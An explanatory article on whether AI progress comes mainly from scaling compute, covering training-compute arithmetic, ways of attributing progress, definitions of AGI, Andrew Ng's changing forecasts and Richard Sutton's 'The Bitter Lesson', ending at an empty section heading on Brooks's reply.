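# Is AI progress driven mainly by scaling compute? What leading researchers have said about the path to general intelligence, and how their forecasts fared

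## What it means to say that compute drives AI progress

Artificial intelligence (AI) has improved quickly since about 2010, and over the same years its developers have trained their systems on ever larger computers. Machine-learning researchers disagree about how much of this improvement came from the larger computers, and about whether more computing power would be enough to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely, AI that matches people across cognitive tasks in general. Public debate often treats these disagreements as one, partly because the phrase "compute drives progress" can mean several things.

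### Inputs, and where the compute goes

Most current AI systems are neural networks. A neural network contains many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes these numbers a little at a time so that the network makes fewer mistakes on example data. A language model is a neural network that works on text, which software first splits into tokens, which are words or fragments of words.

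Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, list compute, data and algorithms as the inputs to progress. Compute is computing power, measured as the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs, or FLOP (floating-point operations). The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2025. Data is the material a model trains on, such as web text, images and, increasingly, text written by other models. Algorithms are the methods, including the layout of the network and the procedure for adjusting its parameters. When a new method reaches the same performance with less compute, researchers call this algorithmic progress. The term is used loosely, and *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI, suggests that much of what it covers may be better data.

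Developers use compute on a model at three stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, a language model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. As it learns, its loss falls, which is a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Developers then shape what the model can do in post-training, where they may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model. Inference compute matters more than it once did because "reasoning" models generate long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and they tend to do better on hard problems when they can generate more.

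For most of the past decade, gains came largely from bigger pretraining runs. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and inference. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that post-training the model used more compute than pretraining its base model.

### Counting the operations

The compute of a training run is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The formula goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). For each token, the network multiplies roughly every parameter by an incoming number and adds the result to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter, or 2N. Training must then work backwards through the network to find how each parameter contributed to the error,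 which takes about twice as many operations, or 4N. The total is 6N per token.

Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. These are the dimensions of Chinchilla, which the laboratory DeepMind presented in 2022:

C = 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), which introduced Chinchilla, compared the shortcut with a fuller count for six smaller models. The fuller count was 0.99 to 1.10 times the shortcut, an error that hardly matters when comparing models whose compute differs by factors of thousands.

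Chinchilla also shows that compute alone does not determine performance. DeepMind trained it with about the same amount of compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but gave it a quarter of the parameters and about five times as many tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. DeepMind had found a better way to divide compute between model size and training data, which is algorithmic progress in the sense just given.

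A newer design, the "mixture-of-experts" model, uses only some of its parameters on any one token, so N in the formula should count only those. *UberWeb* (2026) lists an open model, Trinity Large, with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active. For 17 trillion tokens, the formula gives 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all 400 billion parameters would overstate the compute about thirtyfold.

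Inference needs only the forward pass, so it uses about 2N FLOP per token, plus an amount that grows with the length of the text. A 70-billion-parameter model that writes 10,000 tokens before answering uses about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. Training Chinchilla took as much compute as about 420 million such responses, which is not a large number for a popular chatbot.

### Attribution, sufficiency and timing

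People who say that compute drives AI progress may be making any of three claims. The attribution claim is that progress so far came mainly from more compute. The sufficiency claim is that scaling up current methods with more compute will be enough to reach AGI. The timing claim is that AGI will arrive by a stated date.

None of these claims implies another. Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report* makes the attribution claim, calling the scaling of pretraining compute the most important driver of the last decade's advances. Bengio and colleagues say much the same about larger training runs, yet they consider a stall by 2030 plausible, alongside slower progress, continued progress and acceleration. They compare a stall to the history of passenger aircraft, whose speed rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at around 500 knots. Even if more powerful engines caused that entire rise, it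 would not follow that larger engines would keep making airliners faster.

The reverse combination, denying attribution and accepting sufficiency, is just as coherent. A researcher might think that a few inventions produced most of the progress so far, but that all the necessary inventions now exist and only greater scale is needed.

Sufficiency also doesn't determine when AGI will arrive. Suppose AGI needs exactly a million times the compute of today's largest training run. Training compute for the biggest models has been growing about fivefold a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes a little under nine years. If shortages of chips, electricity or money slowed growth to 1.5-fold a year, it would take 34 years. A person can also reject both of the other claims and still expect AGI within a decade, because they expect somebody to invent a better method.

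The claims are also tested by different evidence. Measurements of past progress can at least narrow the answer on attribution, and a timing forecast can be judged right or wrong once its date passes. Sufficiency is harder to test, because failure at one scale never rules out success at the next and because what counts as "present methods" keeps changing. For example, whether reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning extends present methods or is a new idea is partly a matter of taste, so sceptics and enthusiasts can both cite its success as support. In what follows, scaling means using more compute, larger models and more data with broadly the same methods.

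### Two readings of "mainly"

Even the attribution claim is ambiguous, because "mainly" can refer to a share of the improvement or to what would have happened otherwise.

To divide progress between compute and better methods, researchers use the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to rise to match the effect of a better method. If an old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach some level of loss and a new one needs 10²³, the gain is 10. Multiplying the gain by the compute actually used gives "effective compute". Because the two quantities multiply, their logarithms add, and each one's share is its fraction of the total. If training compute rose a thousandfold while methods became ten times as efficient, effective compute rose by four factors of ten, and compute supplied three of them, or 75 per cent. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and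 colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of this type for language models between 2012 and 2023, with about seven factors of ten from compute and a little over four from algorithms, though the paper's own experiments cast doubt on what the second figure measures.

The other reading is counterfactual and concerns how much of the progress would have happened if compute had stood still. In the invented example, that amount is the tenfold gain from methods only if researchers would have found the same methods on the old machines and benefited as much from them there.

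Researchers find better methods largely by trying them out, and the trials use compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and only about a tenth of it on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating synthetic data and other research. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took about 23 and 12 per cent. Experiments tend to keep chips less busy than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, adds that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. If so, a laboratory with a fixed amount of compute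 would miss the most valuable discoveries in particular.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model this dependence in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, capability depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency rises as developers run experiments, though each improvement may be harder to find than the last. If compute for experiments grows at a steady rate g, algorithmic efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate rg, where r depends on how productive experiments are and how fast ideas get harder to find. If training compute also grows at g, effective compute grows at (1 + r)g.

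If r is 0.5, compute's share of the credit is 1/(1 + r), or two thirds, and algorithms get one third. But g multiplies the whole expression, so halving the growth of compute also halves the pace of progress, including the part attributed to algorithms. If compute stopped growing, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would fall towards zero. The same history therefore supports crediting compute with two thirds of progress if we measure shares, and with nearly all of it if we ask how much progress depends on compute growth.

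The strength of this argument depends on an assumption that Whitfill and colleagues themselves call contestable, which is that experiments are limited by compute and not by researchers' labour. They tested part of the model on two families of open language models. Within each family, methods stayed nearly constant, and the length of the software tasks a model could complete rose with training compute roughly as the equations predict. This supports the link from compute to capability but doesn't test the link from experiments to better methods, on which the two readings disagree. If the equations also include labour, some algorithmic progress continues after compute stops growing, provided that the research workforce, human or artificial, keeps growing.

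The readings would differ even if discovering new methods took no compute, because some methods help more on larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues compared small versions of the transformer, the network design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an undemanding level of loss, and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. Researchers who measure only at the larger scale would credit the algorithm with the whole gain, although part of it appeared only because the computers grew. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* likewise concludes that the apparent gains from algorithms would have been much smaller with no increase in compute.

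OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and its successor GPT-5 show how widely the answers can differ. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*, GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks with less compute in its final training. If progress is divided into shares, compute's share of this improvement was therefore zero or negative. But OpenAI's total spending on research compute was rising over the same period, from about $5 billion to about $9 billion a year on uncertain estimates, and some of that presumably paid for finding the methods that let GPT-5 train with less compute. This can't be confirmed, because nobody has observed a decade in which compute stood still, and researchers in such a decade might have worked harder on efficiency.

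### What would count as AGI

Sufficiency and timing both depend on what AGI means, and definitions differ enough to change the answer.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores models on ten broad abilities, including reasoning, working memory, visual processing and speed, each worth 10 per cent of the total. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero on long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new things and retain them. A model with full marks on the other nine abilities would still score only 90 per cent, so anyone who doubts that scaling will ever supply this kind of memory has to reject the claim that scaling is sufficient for AGI under this definition.

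OpenAI's charter instead defines artificial general intelligence in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, 2026). Under this definition, gaps in ability matter only where they stop a system from doing the work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) gives the case for such definitions, that they measure the consequence society cares about, and the main objection, that economic value is not a cognitive property. A practical difficulty is that someone has to decide which occupations count.

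The economic standard is in one respect harder to meet than the test proposed by Hendrycks and colleagues, because outperforming people at most paid work takes specialised expertise that they deliberately leave out. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a generally intelligent system could be too slow or too expensive to be economically useful, while narrow systems for tasks such as drug discovery could have huge economic effects without approaching AGI. Two forecasters who both name 2030 may therefore be expecting different events, and one could be right and the other wrong.

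## What Andrew Ng said in 2017, before and since

Andrew Ng is a computer scientist who joined the Stanford faculty in 2002 and later led AI research at Google and at the Chinese search company Baidu. In 2017 he said that AI had taken off because of larger computers and datasets. But he rejected the claim that scale was enough to reach general intelligence, saying that nobody yet had a clear path to higher levels of intelligence. He still holds roughly this position, although some years before 2017 he had hoped that scale might be enough.

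### The proposal to Google

In 2010 Ng proposed to Google's leadership that the company train neural networks on vast amounts of data with a lot of computing power. According to a 2023 profile in TIME, he suggested that this could lead to AGI, at a time when talking about AGI could make a researcher look like a crank. Google accepted the proposal, and Ng founded the Google Brain research team.

His hope rested on the idea that much of human intelligence might come from a single learning algorithm. Jeff Hawkins's book *On Intelligence*, which raises this possibility, had influenced him, he recalled on the Ask More of AI podcast episode *The Next Big Questions in AI Research with Andrew Ng*. Ng reasoned that if the brain used a thousand different algorithms, researchers would take forever to find them all, but if it used one or a few, a simple algorithm with a lot of data might reproduce much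 of intelligence within a lifetime. He therefore gave Google Brain the mission of building very large neural networks.

He also wanted those networks to learn from unlabelled data (unsupervised learning). Children mostly learn this way, he pointed out, since no parent has the patience to name every object over and over. In 2012 the team used 16,000 processors to run a network over 10 million YouTube videos, and the network began to pick out cats, as strategy+business' *An Advocate of Deep Learning* recounts. But the commercial successes of the next few years came from labelled data, and Ng later said he had got the timing wrong.

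### Engine and fuel

By 2015 Ng was Baidu's chief scientist and was comparing AI to a rocket, which needs a huge engine to leave the ground and a lot of fuel to reach orbit. The fuel was always data. In an interview with Garling (2015), *Why ‘Deep Learning’ Is a Mandate for Humans, Not Just Machines*, the engine was the neural network. A few months later, in Harris (2015), *Baidu’s chief scientist explains why computers won’t take over the world*, Ng said the engines were large computers. The two versions are compatible, because developers need large computers to train large networks, but only the second is directly about compute.

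Ng told Harris that increases in computing power and data drove a lot of the progress in machine learning, which he called an unpopular opinion in academia. He added that the bottleneck shifts between the two. Over the previous decade, he said, data had grown faster than people could build computers to process it, but by 2015 computing power was catching up and sometimes exceeding what the data required.

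If the comparison is right, dividing the credit makes little sense, since nobody can split a rocket's altitude between its engine and its fuel. We can only ask what increasing one alone would do, and that depends on which is in short supply. In Ng's terms, Gopher had too much engine for its fuel, and DeepMind corrected the balance in Chinchilla.

In the same interview, Ng said he did not expect this approach to reach general intelligence because nearly all the value of deep learning came from one narrow kind of learning. People learn in many other ways, he said, and researchers had not yet found the right ideas for those.

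### The statements of 2017

Ng gave the fullest version of the argument in a talk at Stanford's business school. The school published a summary by Lynch (2017) on 11 March, and The Singju Post published a transcript of the whole event, *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity*.

Ng said that almost all the money AI was making came from supervised learning. A developer collects many examples of an input A with the correct response B, then trains a network to produce B from A. For example, A might be an email and B a 1 or 0 indicating whether it is spam, or A might be a recording and B its transcript. Baidu had trained its speech recogniser on 50,000 hours of transcribed audio and expected to reach about 100,000 hours that year, which is more than eleven years of audio.

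Many of the ideas behind these systems were decades old, and Ng used a graph of performance against the amount of data to explain why they had started to work so well only in about the last five years. In his graph, older machine-learning methods improved for a while as data grew and then levelled off. Small neural networks did somewhat better, larger ones better still, and only a very large network kept improving. Training a network of that size took a great deal of computation, which faster chips and especially graphics processors had made practical. Leading laboratories were therefore putting supercomputing specialists and machine-learning researchers on the same teams.

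Ng's graph was a sketch without numbers. He argued that hardware and datasets made the difference because they were new, while the ideas were old. That timing is good evidence that compute was necessary, but weaker evidence that new methods contributed little, because researchers had been improving methods too. A few months after the talk, researchers at Google, some from Ng's old team, published the transformer. Gundlach and colleagues later found that it needed much less compute than the older LSTM to reach the same loss.

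Ng also left compute off his list of what businesses lacked. He said talent was the scarcest resource, followed by data. Baidu had trained its face recogniser on 200 million images, when the largest academic papers used perhaps 15 million, and it launched some products mainly to collect data. An audience member asked what would happen if Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, ended. In a forecast that held up well, Ng answered that he had seen credible plans from chipmakers and was confident that the kind of computation neural networks use would keep scaling for several years.

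Ng was vaguer about the long term than some accounts suggest. He saw no clear path to sentient AI and said the necessary breakthrough might take decades, hundreds of years or thousands of years. Lynch's summary omits only the decades. The range is so wide that nothing that has happened since could contradict it. Sentience also differs from AGI, because it concerns whether a system has experiences rather than what it can do. Ng seems to have conflated the two in those years, and Samsung Catalyst's summary of another of his talks does the same.

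In January 2017, at the consumer electronics show CES, Ng had gone further. Lashinsky (2017), in *Yes, AI Will Kill Jobs. Humans Will Dream Up Better Ones*, reports that Ng found it inconceivable that computers could learn to think, given how little anyone knows about the human brain. This is not a strong argument, and it is hard to reconcile with the Stanford talk, where Ng said that neural networks and brains are so different that comparing them was no longer much use. If engineers are not copying the brain, they may be able to build a thinking computer without understanding it.

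His better reason for doubt was that supervised learning depends on people to label the data. In an early 2017 TIME interview, *He Helped Create the ‘Google Brain.’ Here’s What He Thinks About AI Now*, he said that a breakthrough in unsupervised learning would open up vastly more data.

### One second of thought

Ng's best-known statement from this period is a rule of thumb that if a typical person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, AI can probably automate it now or in the near future. He published it in the Harvard Business Review in Ng (2016), *What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can’t Do Right Now*, and repeated it at CES and at Stanford. He had devised it for Baidu's product managers after someone else told them to assume that AI could do anything.

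The rule follows from how supervised learning works. A judgement that a person makes at a glance goes from input to response in a single step, so a pair of A and B captures all of it. Ng also gave three reasons why AI tends to advance fastest on tasks that people can already do: human success proves that the task is possible, people can supply the labelled examples, and they can explain the machine's mistakes.

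Strictly, the rule covers only short tasks. Ng admitted that it would be wrong about some quick tasks that AI could not do and some slow ones that it could. But in practice the product managers were using it to tell what AI could do from what it couldn't, so it is fair to test how well it separates the two.

Ng's one-second rule did well on perception. By 2017 Baidu's staff were entering their headquarters by face recognition instead of with a badge. A study by Stanford, Baidu and the University of Washington found that people entered text on a phone three times faster by speaking than by typing. Stanford News (2019) describes an algorithm that checked chest X-rays for 14 conditions and did as well as radiologists on most of them, although a radiologist may well spend longer than a second on an X-ray.

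Driving was harder because the one-second rule does not account for how often the answer has to be right. One of the quick tasks in Ng's article was deciding whether a car is about to hit a pedestrian. Software could soon do this most of the time, but a car needs the right answer almost every time. Ng had told Garling in 2015 that machine learning was good at raising accuracy from 90 to 99 per cent, but that 99.99 per cent was a challenge. If a car makes one such decision every second, it makes a mistake every 100 seconds at 99 per cent accuracy, and still makes one about every three hours at 99.99 per cent.

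Ng's separate forecast for self-driving cars has fared better. He expected them to arrive through small additions over perhaps 20 years. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* notes that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo's robotaxis had logged millions of hours and were still working up to highways and snow.

Most people can find the right button on a simple web page in about a second, but Ng wrote at the end of 2025 that language models still could not use simple websites reliably.

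Ng also knew of exceptions on the other side. He told the Stanford audience that Amazon recommended books to him better than his wife did, because it had data on far more of what he browsed and read. And engineers could build systems for longer tasks by combining short ones, though the ingenuity lay in how they combined them. In a self-driving car, one component finds the other vehicles, another predicts where they will go, another plans a path, and another turns the wheel.

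Language models have since taken over much of the joining. On the podcast, recorded around the time of the TIME profile, Ng described agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. He found the idea exciting but said it didn't work well and he wouldn't use it in a real product. By 2026 agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the rule no longer described the limit of what AI could do, at least in programming.

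Language models still work in very short steps, as a defender of the rule could point out. A model produces one token from the text so far, adds it to the text and starts again, so a day's work is a long series of quick responses. But in 2017 nobody knew how to keep such a series coherent over thousands of steps, and the reinforcement learning that helps with this rewards a model for how the whole attempt turns out, instead of supplying a correct B for every A.

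### What language models changed

In 2018 the writer Martin Ford interviewed Ng for a book in which other researchers guessed when AGI would arrive. In the extract from the publisher, Packt, Ng begins by saying that supervised learning would transform many industries and that there was a lot of room to invent something better.

Pretraining, a better approach, was already on its way. It uses ordinary text to supply both the input and the correct response, so nobody has to label anything. Ng counts this as a form of unsupervised learning, and it opened up far more data, as he had told TIME it would. He also saw its importance early, a little over two years before ChatGPT appeared. By his account on the podcast, he wrote in his newsletter, The Batch, in September 2020 that OpenAI's language model GPT-3 pointed to a significant change in how computers process text and that scaling up would improve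 it further.

This history does not clearly favour either Ng's 2017 view or his 2010 proposal. He was right in 2017 that supervised learning on labelled examples would not go far enough and that researchers should look for ways to learn without labels. But in 2010 he had proposed making networks very large and feeding them unlabelled data, which is roughly how GPT-3 was made, with enough compute. Ng said on the podcast that scaling models up had worked, so part of the recipe was correct, but that reaching human-level AI had proved harder than he expected when he was younger and, he thought, more naive.

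For a time, Ng's own work moved away from scale. In *Unbiggen AI* (Strickland, 2022), he explained that network designs made for hundreds of millions of images do not work with only 50, but that 50 really good examples can be enough to build a system that inspects products for defects. He had once trained a face recogniser on 350 million images, but many industries will never have that much data, so he urged them to improve the data they had. This is consistent with his rocket comparison, but adds that the quality of the data matters as well as the quantity.

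Ng made his plainest statement on whether scaling is enough in a 2023 TIME profile. He saw no reason why AGI would not arrive someday, but it felt "quite far" to him. He was very confident that scaling up existing transformer networks would not be enough on its own, and that more technical breakthroughs were needed. The qualification "on its own" matters because laboratories have since added reinforcement learning and long reasoning to their transformers, and Ng could count these additions among the needed breakthroughs.

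### Letters and interviews, 2025 and 2026

Ng's later statements are more specific about timing. In November 2025 he wrote in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a letter in The Batch, that AI able to do any intellectual task a human can was still "decades away or longer". PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI* reports that he gave the same answer in a February 2026 interview. Unlike the range he offered at Stanford, this forecast would be wrong if such a system appeared in the early 2030s.

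He explained his reasons in December 2025, in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*. The first language models became general by training on the public web, which covers a huge range of subjects. Once developers had used nearly all the open text, progress took more work. To make a model good at a particular programming language or area of medicine, researchers now find or generate a lot of data on it, clean it, remove duplicates and paraphrase it. To teach a model to use a web browser, they build many simulated environments where it can practise a narrow set of tasks. People read far less text and practise far less, yet they can handle a wider range of work. *Andrew Ng Joins Ongoing Row on AGI, Calls it ‘Limited’*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Ng made a similar point to NBC News, citing the complexity of the training recipes.

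If this is how models improve, compute matters less than it did in the rocket comparison, because much of each gain comes from people deciding what to train the model on. It also suggests that a bigger computer alone would not close the gap with human learning. Ng still expected the piecemeal work to keep producing rapid progress, helped by the models' limited ability to generalise.

One weakness in this argument is that preparing data and building practice environments are largely software jobs, and Ng himself says that AI is very good at writing code. If models can do most of this work, a lab could cover thousands of narrow skills without thousands of researchers, and progress could be piecemeal but still very fast. Whether the result would count as general intelligence depends on how well the models handle tasks nobody prepared them for.

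In January 2026, Ng proposed a test for AGI that checks for this, in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence*. A judge designs a work assignment lasting several days, which the AI or a skilled professional carries out on a computer with internet access and ordinary software. The assignment might be to train as a call-centre operator and then take calls, with feedback along the way. The AI passes if it does the work as well as the skilled human. Because the judge reveals nothing in advance, developers cannot tune a model to the questions the way they do, at least indirectly, with published benchmarks. The model also has to learn on the job, which involves long-term memory, an area where Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero.

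The test is easier than Ng's definition in that a call-centre assignment involves no driving. By February he was listing learning to drive among the intellectual tasks that an AGI must manage. A system could therefore pass the test years before it met the definition, and Ng's estimate of "decades" refers to the definition. He also did not say how many different assignments a system should have to pass, and one success would show little about generality.

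In nine years, Ng's yardstick went from a second of thought to several days of work. The idea he considers missing has also changed, from learning without labels to learning as broadly and efficiently as people do. He seems always to have meant AGI to cover everything people can do intellectually, so filling one gap was never going to be enough. Critics could say he moved the goalposts, but that seems less fair. Still, the gap he described in 2017 closed much sooner than his talk of centuries suggested, which is a reason to be careful with his present estimate.

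He has also become less worried about jobs. In 2017 he called job displacement the next big problem that Silicon Valley would cause, and said that many people whose jobs his friends' projects threatened had no idea. In October 2026 he told an audience in New Delhi that AI "just doesn't work that well yet" and could not destroy the vast majority of jobs, as NDTV's *Keep Learning New Skills, Jobs Will be There* reports. His example was software engineering, the field he thinks AI has affected most, where American job postings had risen. NDTV cites figures from the recruitment site Indeed showing that software postings rose by nearly 15 per cent between February 2025 and June 2026, while postings overall fell by 7 per cent. Senior roles made up 71 per cent of the increase.

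These figures are stronger evidence about the demand for programmers than about what AI can do. Ng's own explanation is that employers are hiring more engineers because AI makes each one more productive. If he is right, postings could keep rising while the models take on more of the work.

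## 2018 and 2019: the argument that compute beats built-in knowledge

Andrew Ng's 2017 graph showed large networks improving with more data, but it had no numbers on it. In May 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, published *AI and compute* (2018), which reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's law, would have produced sevenfold growth. The first version gave a 3.5-month doubling time and a twelvefold figure for the Moore's law comparison, which AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* (2018) preserved.

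Ten months later Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argued that AI had always advanced this way, with methods that could use more computing power beating methods into which researchers had built their own knowledge. Sutton did not say that compute is all AI needs, though people often cite him for that view. By 2025 he was telling the companies with the most compute that they were on the wrong track.

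### What OpenAI counted

Amodei and Hernandez counted the operations used to train a single model, because they thought this number would track the power of the best models most closely. They chose fairly well-known results that used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough detail to estimate it. The series runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself.

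The fuller version of the analysis, OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, includes the arithmetic. AlexNet's developers passed 1.2 million images through the network 90 times, and each image took about 0.75 billion multiplications, each with an addition. Training takes six operations for each of these pairs, as in C = 6ND:

1.2 × 10⁶ × 90 × 0.75 × 10⁹ × 6 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

As a check, Amodei and Hernandez also estimated compute from the hardware. Two graphics processors running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed perform about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ operations. They aimed to be within a factor of two or three of the true figure, which is accurate enough to measure a 300,000-fold increase.

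The count measures an input, so it cannot show how much of AI's improvement came from compute. Amodei and Hernandez named algorithms and data as the other inputs and said they had tracked compute because it was unusually easy to measure. They also listed important results that had needed little compute. The transformer was one of the most consequential inventions of the period, yet they estimated that it took about 16 times as much compute as AlexNet and less than a ten-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero.

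Chips improved, but OpenAI attributed the growth in training compute mainly to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Between 2012 and 2014, most results in the series used one to eight graphics processors, and in the next two years large projects used 10 to 100. In a 2019 addendum, OpenAI extended the record back to 1959 and found that training compute had doubled about every two years until 2012, in line with Moore's law. Booms and busts in AI funding barely affected this trend.

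### Growth since 2018

Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. The largest runs used hardware costing a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so they judged that absolute limits were far away. The limits were closer than this suggests, because a 200,000-fold increase from $5 million to $1 trillion takes little more than five years at tenfold growth a year, unless chips become much cheaper. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, called the growth astoundingly fast and examined what would happen if it continued.

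Growth slowed but remained very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, or about 10,000-fold in total. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly a billion times AlexNet. If the largest run had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017, it would have been some 50,000 times larger than Grok 4 by the time Grok 4 came out. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI's series counted headline results of every kind and AlphaGo Zero was exceptionally large for 2017.

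Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. It calculates that a run of more than about nine months makes little economic sense, because a developer could do better by waiting for newer chips and methods. If current trends continue, the leading developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that they would have to add chips faster or accept slower growth.

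A company's total compute can grow much faster than its largest training run. OpenAI had about 17 times as much computing power at the end of 2025 as two years earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). But it also needs chips to serve its users and run experiments. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that one very large run would probably have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Data centers could handle bigger runs than GPT-4's. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that the largest single site could complete more than 20 runs of that size every month.

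### The argument of The Bitter Lesson

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, started from the fact that the cost of each computing operation has dropped exponentially for decades. Researchers nonetheless tend to plan as if the computer they have now were the only one they will ever have. On a fixed computer, building in what people know about chess or speech is one of the few ways to do better. If computing power per dollar doubles every two years, it grows less than threefold during a three-year project but about a thousandfold over 20 years. A clever piece of built-in knowledge may well help more than the growth in computing power during the three-year project.

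Sutton then claimed that researchers have repeatedly built their knowledge into AI systems. This always helped at first and pleased the researchers, he wrote, but progress later levelled off, and the built-in knowledge even got in the way. He said this happened because time spent adding knowledge is time not spent on methods that scale, and because researchers become attached to the approach they have invested in. The additions also make a system more complicated and harder to combine with general methods.

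Sutton argued that two kinds of method, search and learning, keep improving however much compute becomes available. In search, a program tries many possibilities, such as sequences of moves, and picks the best. In learning, it adjusts itself in response to data or experience. Because the breakthroughs eventually came from these methods, Sutton concluded that researchers should work on them and stop trying to write down the contents of minds. He argued that the world is endlessly complex and that people should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover that complexity for itself.

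Sutton's explanation fits the long run better than the years just before he wrote. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while growth at the pace of Moore's law would have been only sevenfold. Cheaper computation has accounted for more of the growth recently, but still less than half. Epoch AI finds that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has risen 49 per cent a year since 2023, while training compute has grown fivefold a year. On a logarithmic scale, the first is about a quarter of the second. If spending stopped rising, general methods would still gain on those that rely on built-in knowledge, but more slowly. A thousandfold increase in training compute takes a little over four years at the present rate, and would take about 17 years from cheaper chips alone.

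### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Sutton's first example is chess. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 by searching deeply through possible moves. Most computer-chess researchers had been trying to capture how people understand the game, and the result dismayed them. Some said that brute force was not a general strategy and not how people played. The example is better evidence for search than for leaving out human knowledge, because Deep Blue's chips were made for chess and its developers had tuned its scoring of positions by hand with help from grandmasters. Sutton also notes that learning played little part in Deep Blue.

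The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Sutton writes that researchers had put enormous effort into avoiding search, and that all of it proved irrelevant or worse once programs searched effectively at scale. This time learning mattered too. By playing against itself, a program learned to estimate how likely each position was to lead to a win. This estimate, called a value function, meant the program did not have to follow every line of play to the end. AlphaGo Zero, which started with only the rules, became stronger than DeepMind's earlier AlphaGo, which had started from records of human games.

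Econlib, an economics website, calls game-playing AI a clean natural experiment in favour of Sutton. It is the clearest of his cases, but DeepMind changed the network and the search between the two programs, and also stopped training on human games. Games also suit these methods unusually well because their rules are exact, so a program can work out the result of any move and generate as much practice as its computers allow.

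Sutton's example from speech recognition is a competition in the 1970s sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Some entrants used knowledge of words, of phonemes (the basic sounds of a language) and of the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unobserved states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. Sutton says that the statistical methods took more computation and won, and that they came to dominate language processing over the following decades. Deep learning went further in the same direction. Deep Speech 2, from Ng's laboratory at Baidu, was trained on about 12,000 hours of recordings and, by OpenAI's estimates, used around 50 times as much compute as AlexNet.

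In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges, or for simple solids that might make up an object. Later they designed SIFT features, which describe small patches of an image with numbers that change little when the image is enlarged or rotated. Neural networks that learned their own features from examples then did much better, and AlexNet's result in 2012 convinced many researchers of this.

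Sutton picked these four cases himself and gave no error rates or compute figures for any of them. In speech and vision, datasets grew along with computers, so some of the progress came from data. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites two more systematic checks. A review of 20 years of papers from a leading computer-vision conference found that the field had strongly adhered to the lesson, although what researchers publish is only indirect evidence of what works. The other study, on reinforcement learning, found that general ways of stabilising a network's training did significantly better across many tasks than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning.

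### Brooks's reply

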